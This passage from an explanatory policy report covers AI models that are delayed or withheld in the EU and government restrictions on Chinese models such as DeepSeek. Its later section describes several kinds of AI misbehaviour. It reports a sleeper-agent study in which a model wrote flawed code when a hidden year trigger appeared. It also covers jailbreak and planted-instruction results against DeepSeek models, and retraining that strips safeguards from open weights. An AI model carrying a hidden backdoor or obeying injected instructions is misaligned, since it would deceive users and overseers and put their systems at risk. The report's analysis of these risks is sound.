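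Threats from Washington could also discourage countries from copying EU rules. Brazil is considering a digital markets bill that would put the largest platforms under special competition rules, much like the EU's Digital Markets Act. *House to vote on Big Tech rules* (Ribeiro, 2026) reports that Washington calls the rules a trade barrier, and *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) reported growing American trade pressure on 1 December. Despite this pressure, the Chamber of Deputies passed the bill within days, and the Senate will decide next (The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026). The AI bill remains stuck in the same chamber, for reasons that seem mainly domestic.

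## Models delayed or withheld in the European Union

A developer that does not want to apply EU rules worldwide or keep a separate European version can stay out of the EU market. The leading American developers have not done this, but they have sometimes withheld a single model or feature from the EU, either for a few weeks or with no release date. Press reports often group these cases together, although what people in the EU can use differs considerably from case to case.

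| What the company does | What people in the EU get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the release | The same product, later | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the web in 2024 |
| Never releases the product | Nothing | A model that its developer replaces before it reaches the EU |
| Releases a reduced version | Some functions or devices only | Apple's Siri AI, on Macs but not iPhones |
| Excludes the EU in the licence | A file they may be able to download but have no right to use | Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 |

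When a company gives no date, outsiders can't tell whether a product is delayed or permanently withheld until it arrives or a newer one replaces it.

### How often it has happened

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK the figure was 7 per cent.

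Those percentages correspond to about 41 releases for the EU and 26 for the UK, or 67 in total. GovAI lists 68 delays and non-releases, so it seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places. The share of releases that were late in at least one of the two markets must then be between 11 and 18 per cent.

Meta had the highest rate of late or missing releases of the four companies, at about 26 per cent in the EU and about 15 per cent in the UK.

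Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model of the day. GovAI checked this against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models. People in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model, and people in the EU waited only once. Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus on its website for Americans in March 2024 and for EU users 71 days later, in May. European businesses could use the model through the API from the first day, so the obstacle was probably the consumer service, for instance how it handled people's conversations, rather than the model.

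Delays also became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. It suggests two reasons: the companies grew from research groups into commercial businesses with compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere, and regulators in the EU and the UK explained how data protection law applies to language models.

### How GovAI assigned causes

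GovAI's researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release. They attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, while allowing that other causes may have contributed. They attributed nine others to causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three cases are in neither group.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where a company had trained a model on personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video faced more regulatory problems than text products, probably because a photograph or voice recording can identify someone even without a name.

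The UK kept its version of the GDPR when it left the EU, so its data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's. GovAI thinks the EU saw more delays than the UK because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to clarify it. Language may also explain a little of the gap, since American products need no translation for Britain.

GovAI calls its attributions tentative. The figure of 56 may be too high, because the best public evidence of why a company held a model back is often the company's own announcement, and blaming a regulator is less embarrassing than admitting that a product does not work yet.

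### What the count leaves out

The sample consists of four American companies and omits Apple, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and every Chinese laboratory. Because the count compares Europe with the United States, it also misses any model that a developer delayed everywhere to meet a European rule, which would be a kind of Brussels effect.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or stopped a release, but its data could hardly have shown the effect of enforcement. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the eight years studied, and the Commission's power to impose fines began two months after the data ended. The clean record of early 2026 suggests that duties without fines did not keep these four companies' public models out of the EU. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the researchers'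 warning that enforcement could still create barriers.

Repeating the count for the period since August 2026 could separate the effects of the AI Act from those of data protection law, because the UK has similar data protection rules but no AI Act. If enforcement of the Act were causing delays, the gap between the EU and the UK, which was four percentage points in GovAI's data, should widen.

Other EU rules may matter more in future. Markeviciute notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) is also fairly new, and that the EU is reviewing its copyright rules for AI, which could hold back more models if the EU applies them rigidly.

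### Meta's multimodal Llama models

Meta used the licence to restrict its Llama models. The models are open-weight, so Meta cannot control access to them the way Anthropic controls access to its website.

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. A month earlier the Irish data protection authority had asked Meta to pause a plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still intended to release the models in the UK.

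Llama 3.2 followed in September 2024, with two small text models and two larger ones that could also interpret images. Its terms did not license the image models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, but Europeans could still use the text models. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, all the models were multimodal, and the exclusion covered the whole family.

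The terms made an exception for end users of products that contain the models. A company in Munich could not build a tool on the Llama 3.2 image models, but a competitor in Boston could build one and sell it in Munich. If the concern was that the models had been trained on Europeans' photographs, the exception did not address it, because the Boston company's tool would contain the same model. The exclusion reduced Meta's direct dealings with European companies, and so perhaps its legal risk, but it put those companies at a disadvantage.

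This wording also probably would not keep Meta outside the scope of the AI Act. On the Commission's reading, only an unequivocal exclusion of the EU would do that, and Meta's terms allowed some distribution and use there.

### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, on 8 June 2026. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), issued the same day, EU users would not get it on iPhones or iPads with that year's software, or on the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI to run it. They would get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

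The dispute is about Apple's duty, as a gatekeeper under the DMA, to let rivals' products work with the iPhone. Apple argued that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of this duty would give any virtual assistant direct access to users' private data, and the ability to control other apps, from the day Siri AI launched. It pointed to research showing that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photographs.

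Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, which would let other assistants safely use the same functions as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU before phasing in the intermediary over 18 months.

The Commission refused. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), said the decision was Apple's alone because nothing in the DMA stops it from launching new products. He described Apple's plan as a request for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have an equal chance with iPhone users. He added that the Commission gives no exemptions, and compared this to a police officer not excusing a driver from the speed limit.

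The two accounts are compatible. The DMA allows Apple to launch Siri AI if it meets a condition, which Apple has so far declined to do on the Commission's terms.

In the EU, Apple is launching Siri AI on the Mac but not on the iPhone or iPad. This fits Apple's claim that the DMA is the reason, because the Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the DMA, but not the Mac's. It fits the security argument less well. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* observes that the Mac is relatively unrestricted and already runs other companies' software, with privacy and security risks of its own.

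Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the matter by video on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports no launch date from the call. Apple released its major software updates on 14 September (Apple, 2026), but iPhones in the EU did not get the new assistant. On 13 October the company announced that it would not sell HomeView, a $299 smart-home controller, in the EU either, because iPhones there still lacked Siri AI. *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that Apple was still looking for "a path forward" with the EU and gave no timeline.

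Siri AI may turn out to be delayed in the EU rather than withheld. Apple held back its first set of AI features too, and they reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about half a year after American ones (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple also left China out of the new assistant's launch, according to MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026).

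This is the clearest case of withholding since the AI Office gained its powers in August 2026, though it is unrelated to them. GovAI's count ends too early to include the frontier models released since then.

### Tencent's licence

The Chinese company Tencent (2025) released the weights of HunyuanImage 3.0, an image-generation model, under a licence that opens by stating that it does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The company had used the same words in the licence for a video model in December 2024.

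The exclusion goes further than Meta's. It covers everyone in those places, including end users, and applies to the pictures the model generates as well as the model itself. A studio in Tokyo may use HunyuanImage to make an advertisement, but the licence forbids it to display the advertisement in Germany. Under another clause, Tencent claims no rights in the pictures that users generate, so it is unclear how it would enforce the ban. Any dispute would go to a court in Hong Kong.

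Under a licence of this kind, unlike with geofencing, someone in Vienna who can reach the repository may still be able to download the file, and then has to guess how much the terms matter. Arunderan, posting from inside the EU in *Hunyuan License?*, on a forum for people who make AI images and video, could not tell whether it was lawful to use the video model at all, or to put the results on YouTube.

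The licence gives no reason for excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea. The AI Act cannot be the whole explanation, because the UK has no statute on frontier models and South Korea's AI law had not taken effect when Tencent wrote these terms. All three places have strict data protection laws, which may be part of the reason. Tencent's wording comes much closer than Meta's to the unequivocal exclusion that the Commission asks for. A European company that ignored it could take on the provider's duties without having a licence.

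Tencent has since dropped the geographical restrictions on its main language model, Hy3. They applied to the preview released in April 2026 but not to the full version, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. The full version has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use the model anywhere. The AI Act's duties were already in force when Tencent released it, so they were evidently not enough to keep the company away. On the model's discussion page, a user in the EU thanked Tencent for listening to feedback and removing the "EU license blocks". Another user linked to a Tencent translation model that still had the exclusion.

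### Why companies hold products back

A company may keep a product out of the EU because it does not know what the law requires, because it wants to pressure regulators, or because the product is not ready.

If uncertainty causes the delays, they should become rarer as regulators explain the law, even if its text stays the same. GovAI's figures roughly fit this pattern. The EU and the UK had different rates of delay under similar statutes but different regulators, which also supports this explanation. Companies have a financial reason to wait too, because a large GDPR fine could cost them far more than a few months without one feature in Europe.

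Bill Echikson, a digital policy researcher quoted in *Innovation Gap* (Burke, 2025), also blamed uncertainty, especially about penalties, but thought companies might be "making a political point about overregulation" as well. Meta and Apple have both shown signs of this. Meta joined other companies in an open letter demanding clearer European rules on AI a few days before it released Llama 3.2 without EU rights to the image models. Apple put the DMA in the headline of its announcement. According to a French journalist cited by Pixel Envy, Apple also says none of its engineers is working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors, which suggests it is waiting for the Commission to give way.

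Public complaints are weak evidence of bargaining, because a company that could not comply would also complain. It would be stronger evidence if a company released an unchanged product as soon as a regulator made a concession.

Ordinary product reasons for delays probably get too little attention. OpenAI left out the EU and the UK when it launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, and Burke attributed this to Europe's legal landscape. But OpenAI had so many customers on the first day that it paused new sign-ups, so a shortage of computing power could explain part of the delay. The company opened Sora to Europeans less than three months later.

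Of the three explanations, uncertainty about data protection best fits the models in GovAI's data, since it accounts for the difference from Britain, the extra trouble with images and sound, and the decline over time. It does not fit Siri AI, because Apple knows what the Commission wants and disagrees with it about the terms and the timing. That case looks much more like bargaining.

### Restricted models and ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

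Developers release some models only to chosen organisations, wherever they are in the world, because the models' abilities, usually in hacking or biology, could do serious harm if misused. GovAI found several such releases in early 2026, including GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos, and treated them separately from its finding that no public release came late. When Europeans cannot get one of these models, the reason is normally the developer's choice of partners rather than a European rule.

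Anthropic's Mythos caused the most friction. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the first organisations to get it were mainly American, including government agencies, companies and several banks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no power to demand access, could also test the model. The EU did not have access, though it was about to gain the power to demand it.

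Euro area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for access after they learned that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks and governments use every day. The Next Web reported that no European institution could see the findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August.

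At the end of May, Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would secure its access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Within two weeks, the US export order had interrupted all foreign access. The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5, three months after selected partners received it (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)).

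OpenAI gave ENISA access to its models faster than Anthropic did. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber and also received GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got Astra about a week after the release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

The Next Web's article overstates the AI Act's role when it treats ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. The Act gives the power to evaluate a model to the Commission, not to ENISA, and the Commission has not said whether its new powers influenced Anthropic. The agreement in principle came two months before those powers began, so they could at most have sped up the last stage. Neither side has disclosed which version of Mythos ENISA is testing, and a version with different safeguards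 could give different results.

GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is. That seems right for the most capable restricted models. Europeans waited longer for Mythos 5 than the 71 days they waited for Claude 3 Opus, and EU law did not require the delay.

### What a delay costs, and when it means the law is working

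How much users lose from a delay depends on how long it lasts and what they can use in the meantime. Suppose a translator in Prague has an assistant that saves 30 minutes each working day, and the delayed model would save 36. Over 71 days, or about 50 working days, the translator would lose five hours. Without any assistant, the loss would be 30 hours. Most delays of public models have been closer to the first case, because EU users had other models to choose from.

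Burke describes Europeans who avoided the wait for services such as Sora by using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. They got the product without whatever changes the company was making for Europe.

The harm to businesses can be larger and harder to see. Apple does not let app developers in the EU use or test the new Siri AI features for their iPhone apps, so these developers may fall behind competitors elsewhere, even among customers outside Europe. Without access to Mythos, European banks lacked knowledge of flaws in systems they were still running.

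A delay counts as regulation working if the company uses the time to improve something the law protects, as Google did with privacy in its chatbot Bard. In June 2023 the Irish data protection authority objected that Google had not given it enough information about privacy, and Google postponed the European launch. It released Bard in the EU a month later, with clearer explanations for users and better controls over their data. If Google had changed nothing, Europeans would have waited only because the regulator was slow, and would have received no extra protection.

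By the same test, it is too early to judge the DMA's effect on Siri AI. If Apple ships the assistant with a safe way for competitors to use the same functions, EU users will have a choice that the 18-month plan would have postponed. If Apple never ships it, they will have neither Siri AI nor rivals that can do the same things on an iPhone.

Withholding a model from the EU best protects people there from harm caused by their own use of it, such as misuse of what they type into it. Withholding a powerful hacking model could make them less safe, because an attacker elsewhere could still use it against a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's security staff could not use it for defense.

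## Foreign government bans on Chinese models

Governments can also keep a foreign model out. Their most frequent target so far is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that announced in January 2025 that it had built a rival to ChatGPT at much lower cost. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so people can either use the company's own app or website, which runs on its servers, or download the weights and run the model elsewhere. Most of the restrictions that newspapers call bans apply to the app but not the weights.

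### Five measures that go by the name of a ban

| Measure | Whom it binds | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barring an app from government devices | Civil servants | Australia and Taiwan, February 2025 | No repeal recorded by January 2026 |
| Excluding a supplier from procurement | Government agencies and their contractors | United States, July 2026 | In force |
| Data protection order against a service | The developer | Italy, January 2025; South Korea, February 2025 | South Korea's ended in April 2025; no end to Italy's recorded by January 2026 |
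| Removal from app stores | Apple and Google | Germany, June 2025 | A request, with no outcome recorded by January 2026 |
| General prohibition on dealing with a developer | Everyone in the country | None against DeepSeek | US officials have considered steps in this direction |

Most of these examples come from a Reuters list of national measures that Insurance Journal carried in January 2026.

Bans on government devices are the easiest to adopt, because a government can decide what its own staff install. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices over security risks. Taiwan barred government departments from using it for the same reason, and also because of concerns about censorship and data ending up in China. The Czech government's ban of July 2025 covered all of DeepSeek's services. The Dutch government barred civil servants from the app under a policy on countries with offensive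 cyber programmes. These rules don't stop officials from using DeepSeek at home on their private phones.

Several American states did the same in early 2025, including Texas, New York and Virginia, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Texas later added more companies to its list, including Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). The same update covers the television makers Hisense and TCL and the clothing retailer Shein, so Texas seems to have looked at companies' links to China more than at anything particular to their AI models. India's finance ministry, by contrast, asked its staff to avoid ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, because it was concerned about leaks of confidential documents,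 which are just as possible with an American chatbot.

A data protection order applies to the developer and so affects the general public. Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app because the company had not explained well enough how it used personal data. (Italy's competition authority separately investigated whether DeepSeek warned users that its answers could be false, and closed the case when the company accepted binding commitments.)

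South Korea is the clearest case of a suspension that ended. In mid-February 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that it had neglected some of the country's data protection rules, and the data protection authority announced that new downloads had stopped. People who already had the app could keep using it. The service became available again at the end of April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy for Korean users. The government had separately restricted DeepSeek on its own computers, and the app's return to the public did not determine whether civil servants could use it.

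A German data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek from their app stores. Even if both companies agreed, Germans could still reach DeepSeek's website and download its model weights.

### The order to remove DeepSeek from US federal systems

In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. The order became public on 19 October, when DHS released a notice that appeared the next day in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the order's release date as 24 July, but *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the secretary's letter to 26 June.

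DHS relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed after the government had removed the Russian company Kaspersky's software from its computers. The act set up a council with members from departments including Defense, Justice and Commerce, according to the official rule on govinfo. The council can only recommend an order. The heads of Homeland Security, Defense and national intelligence decide whether to issue it for the systems under their authority, according to the law firm Wiley's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*.

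The act gives suppliers some protection. The council must notify the affected company, which has 30 days to respond. The company can also appeal to a federal court in Washington within 60 days of being notified of the order (Mayer Brown, 2025). On paper, DeepSeek therefore had more chance to object than Anthropic did under the June export order.

Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products immediately or ask for an exception within 60 days of the order. To get an exception, they need a compelling reason, such as a task critical to their mission, and written approval from the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the order became public.

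The order does not cover national security systems. Congress had already restricted DeepSeek in intelligence systems in December 2025, with exceptions for national security purposes and research, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

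Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave several reasons, and all but one of those reported by Bot Mutiny concern the hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to companies' infrastructure. Users hand over personal information when they create an account, prompts may contain sensitive government data, and security researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. Mullin also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Johnson points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

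The order is much broader than most of these reasons support, because it also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Suppose a company in Virginia downloads DeepSeek's weights, runs them on its own servers and sells the Department of Agriculture a document-search tool that uses them. The department would apparently have to remove the tool, even though no prompt leaves Virginia. Only Mullin's point about malware would justify this, and he presented it as a possibility.

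DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names, so it does not prevent an agency from switching to Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen.

### Wider restrictions considered in Washington

American officials have discussed going beyond government systems several times. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four proposals from 2025:

- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
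- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office would issue a public warning about Chinese laboratories.
- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Commerce would use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation stopped all four. An interagency committee did approve adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration then held off on listing them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*.

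Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would probably not stop Americans from getting its models, although Axios cites a source who thinks that listing the laboratories would effectively cut off access without a licence. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, not what they may download from it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its latest model for free.

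By November 2026 the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Disclosure would discourage their use without a new restriction that could anger industry or Beijing.

### The House committees' report

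On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees released the findings of an investigation they had begun in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examines where Chinese open-weight models come from and how American companies acquire them, using Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as case studies.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the House committees' findings. Airbnb's customer-support assistant uses customised versions of Qwen and handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least 5,000 dollars to run. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository for open models. In the latest independent ranking the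 committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

The chairmen made twelve recommendations. They want the government to keep Chinese models out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it, with few exceptions. They would also ban the models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They also propose regular official evaluations of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. According to Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they also recommend an American programme for open-weight models. The Jerusalem Post reports that the chairmen want developers in the programme to have access to federal computing resources and government customers.

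These proposals would let Airbnb keep its assistant, but they would extend federal restrictions from one company to every Chinese developer and from government computers to some private ones.

### How the arguments apply to the app and to the weights

The usual reasons for restricting Chinese models have very different force depending on where the model runs.

| Concern | DeepSeek's own app or website | Weights on the user's own servers |
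|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Applies fully | Does not apply in normal use |
| Censored or slanted answers | Applies | Applies, but users can retrain the model |
| Weak safeguards | Applies, but the company can improve them | Applies, and users can remove the safeguards |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and the company can change the model at any time | Possible, but the model stays the same and users can test it |
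| Economic dependence | Access can end without warning | The copy keeps working, but new versions may not come |

The strongest argument against DeepSeek's app concerns data. The company's privacy policy states that it stores users' requests and uploaded files in China. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* describes an earlier congressional finding that Americans' data also passed through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company.

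Weights do not raise this problem, because they are only a file of numbers. A separate program, often open-source, reads the file and runs the model on whatever computer the user chooses. The file itself sends nothing to DeepSeek, and a cautious user can run the model on a machine without internet access. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on a US provider's servers, so guests' messages do not have to go to Alibaba.

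Some older file formats for model weights can contain executable code, though newer ones store only the numbers. A model that works as an agent, with permission to browse the web or send emails, could also leak data if a flaw or an attacker's instructions led it to. Users can reduce that risk by limiting the agent's permissions, as they should with an American model.

Slanted answers are a problem in both cases, because China's content rules can affect a model's weights as well as the filters around it. The best official evidence is a September 2025 comparison by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, which tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. This is a serious fault in an assistant for history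 teachers but makes little difference to a tool that sorts delivery complaints.

The same evaluation found weak safeguards. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models it tested. But a small bias in the method could not explain differences this large.

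Even strong safeguards would not make open weights safe, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. The House committees cite a test of Zhipu's newest model in which retraining cut the refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, at an estimated cost of 4,400 dollars, according to Bot Mutiny. This worries the committees because the model is so capable. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and that an American frontier developer found it could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Retraining can also remove the safeguards of American open-weight models, so this is an argument against releasing the weights of very capable models from any country.

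*Hidden behaviour* is harder to assess. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to write programs, adding politically sensitive details to some requests. Without such details, 19 per cent of the programs contained vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese content rules.

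A developer could in principle train a model to produce harmful output only when a hidden trigger appears. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a buyer who did not know the trigger could easily miss it in testing. The experiment isn't evidence that any Chinese developer has done this. Ordinary precautions, such as checking the code a model writes before using it, help against both deliberate and accidental flaws.

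The House chairmen emphasise economic dependence most. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telephone network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a five-billion-dollar programme to replace it. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that Beijing also proposed in October 2026 to restrict exports of certain advanced models.

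DoorDash's evidence suggests that the comparison with Huawei overstates how hard it would be to replace Chinese models. The company told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Downloaded weights also keep working if relations with the developer break down, so neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could disable them overnight, the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. They could still withhold the next version, which matters more the faster models improve.

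### Beijing's reply and the charge of protectionism

China's foreign ministry responded on 20 October that it opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology. The commerce ministry was more forceful. *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (闫, 2026) reports that the ministry called the order discriminatory and harmful to fair competition, accused the United States of using administrative power to suppress Chinese companies, and promised "all necessary measures" to protect them.

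The government making that last complaint can itself have foreign AI services blocked under its own rules, but some Americans make a similar objection. David Sacks, who had criticised Anthropic during the dispute in June, wrote that the leading closed laboratories want the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

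OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from a general ban. Chinese open-weight models are often cheaper than theirs, and there are still few American open-weight alternatives. A company that lost access to Qwen might well have to pay an American laboratory instead. This interest in a ban is a good reason to examine the companies' evidence carefully, including an American developer's assessment of Zhipu's model.

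Protectionism explains the narrower measures less convincingly. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use, although neither has a leading frontier developer to protect. The US federal order leaves the private market open, and an agency that removes DeepSeek may still choose another Chinese model. The charge of protectionism is strongest against proposals to restrict private companies' use of weights on their own servers, where the data argument does not apply.

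### Why a ban on weights is hard to enforce

When a government bans an app, it can enforce the ban through the developer, the app stores and the network operators. Someone who has already downloaded a model can run it without any of them. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had not paid one, so officials had no contract or bank transfer to find.

Models also change as they pass from company to company. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the original. The chairmen concede that tracing these derivatives is far harder than finding network equipment. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects products built on DeepSeek to be similarly hard to trace.

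It is unclear when a derivative stops counting as DeepSeek's. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own model. An agency would presumably have to remove these models, since DeepSeek made them. If an American company trained a Llama model on DeepSeek's answers instead, the words "developed using DeepSeek implementations" might or might not cover the result.

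Procurement rules can handle this better than a general ban could. Contractors want government business and have to check published exclusion orders, and the government can require them to disclose which models their products contain. A bill of materials would help, provided each supplier in the chain knows what it bought and reports it honestly.

The federal order may also influence companies it does not bind. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that software firms and cloud providers might choose different models because of the order. A firm that sells the same product to agencies and private customers may replace DeepSeek for both rather than maintain two versions, much as some companies apply an EU rule worldwide.

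To enforce a ban on private use, the government would have to rely on companies that host or distribute the weights. It could order American repositories to delete them, or make cloud providers liable, as the abandoned executive order would have done. That would stop many businesses, because large companies avoid obvious legal risks and few want to run big models on their own machines. But people could still get the weights from a Chinese repository such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or copy them from someone who already had them.

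Criminals would be the people least likely to obey a ban on Chinese models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers more than 18 months earlier.

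## When two countries' requirements conflict

A Chinese company can usually follow Chinese content rules at home and European AI rules abroad. The content rules behind DeepSeek's slanted answers are therefore weaker proof than people often claim that a developer cannot obey Beijing and Brussels at once. Conflicts over who may see a developer's records and examine its models are harder to resolve.

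### Duties that add up, duties that differ and true conflicts

A developer can meet many duties from different countries at the same time. For example, a developer with enough customers in France and South Korea has to appoint one representative in the EU and another in Korea, which costs more than appointing one but satisfies both requirements.

When countries impose different duties, a company can often meet them with separate versions of a product or document. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries. Some documents vary by jurisdiction. OpenAI, for example, has a separate privacy policy for Europe.

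Two countries' laws truly conflict only when one requires what the other prohibits, so that a company cannot obey both. The US Supreme Court used a test of this kind in 1993, in a case about British reinsurers accused of breaking American antitrust law. British law allowed what the reinsurers had done but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both countries by not doing it. For the same reason, a law that merely allows something does not conflict with a foreign law that forbids it.

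A company can sometimes avoid a conflict by leaving one of the two markets, but leaving is more likely to prevent new duties than to end existing ones. A developer that stops selling in Germany in May may still have to answer questions in June about a model it sold there in April.

### China's content rules

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures, the 2023 rules on generative AI services, requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The same article prohibits several kinds of content:

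- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- content that endangers national security or damages the country's image
- incitement to separatism, and content that undermines national unity or social stability
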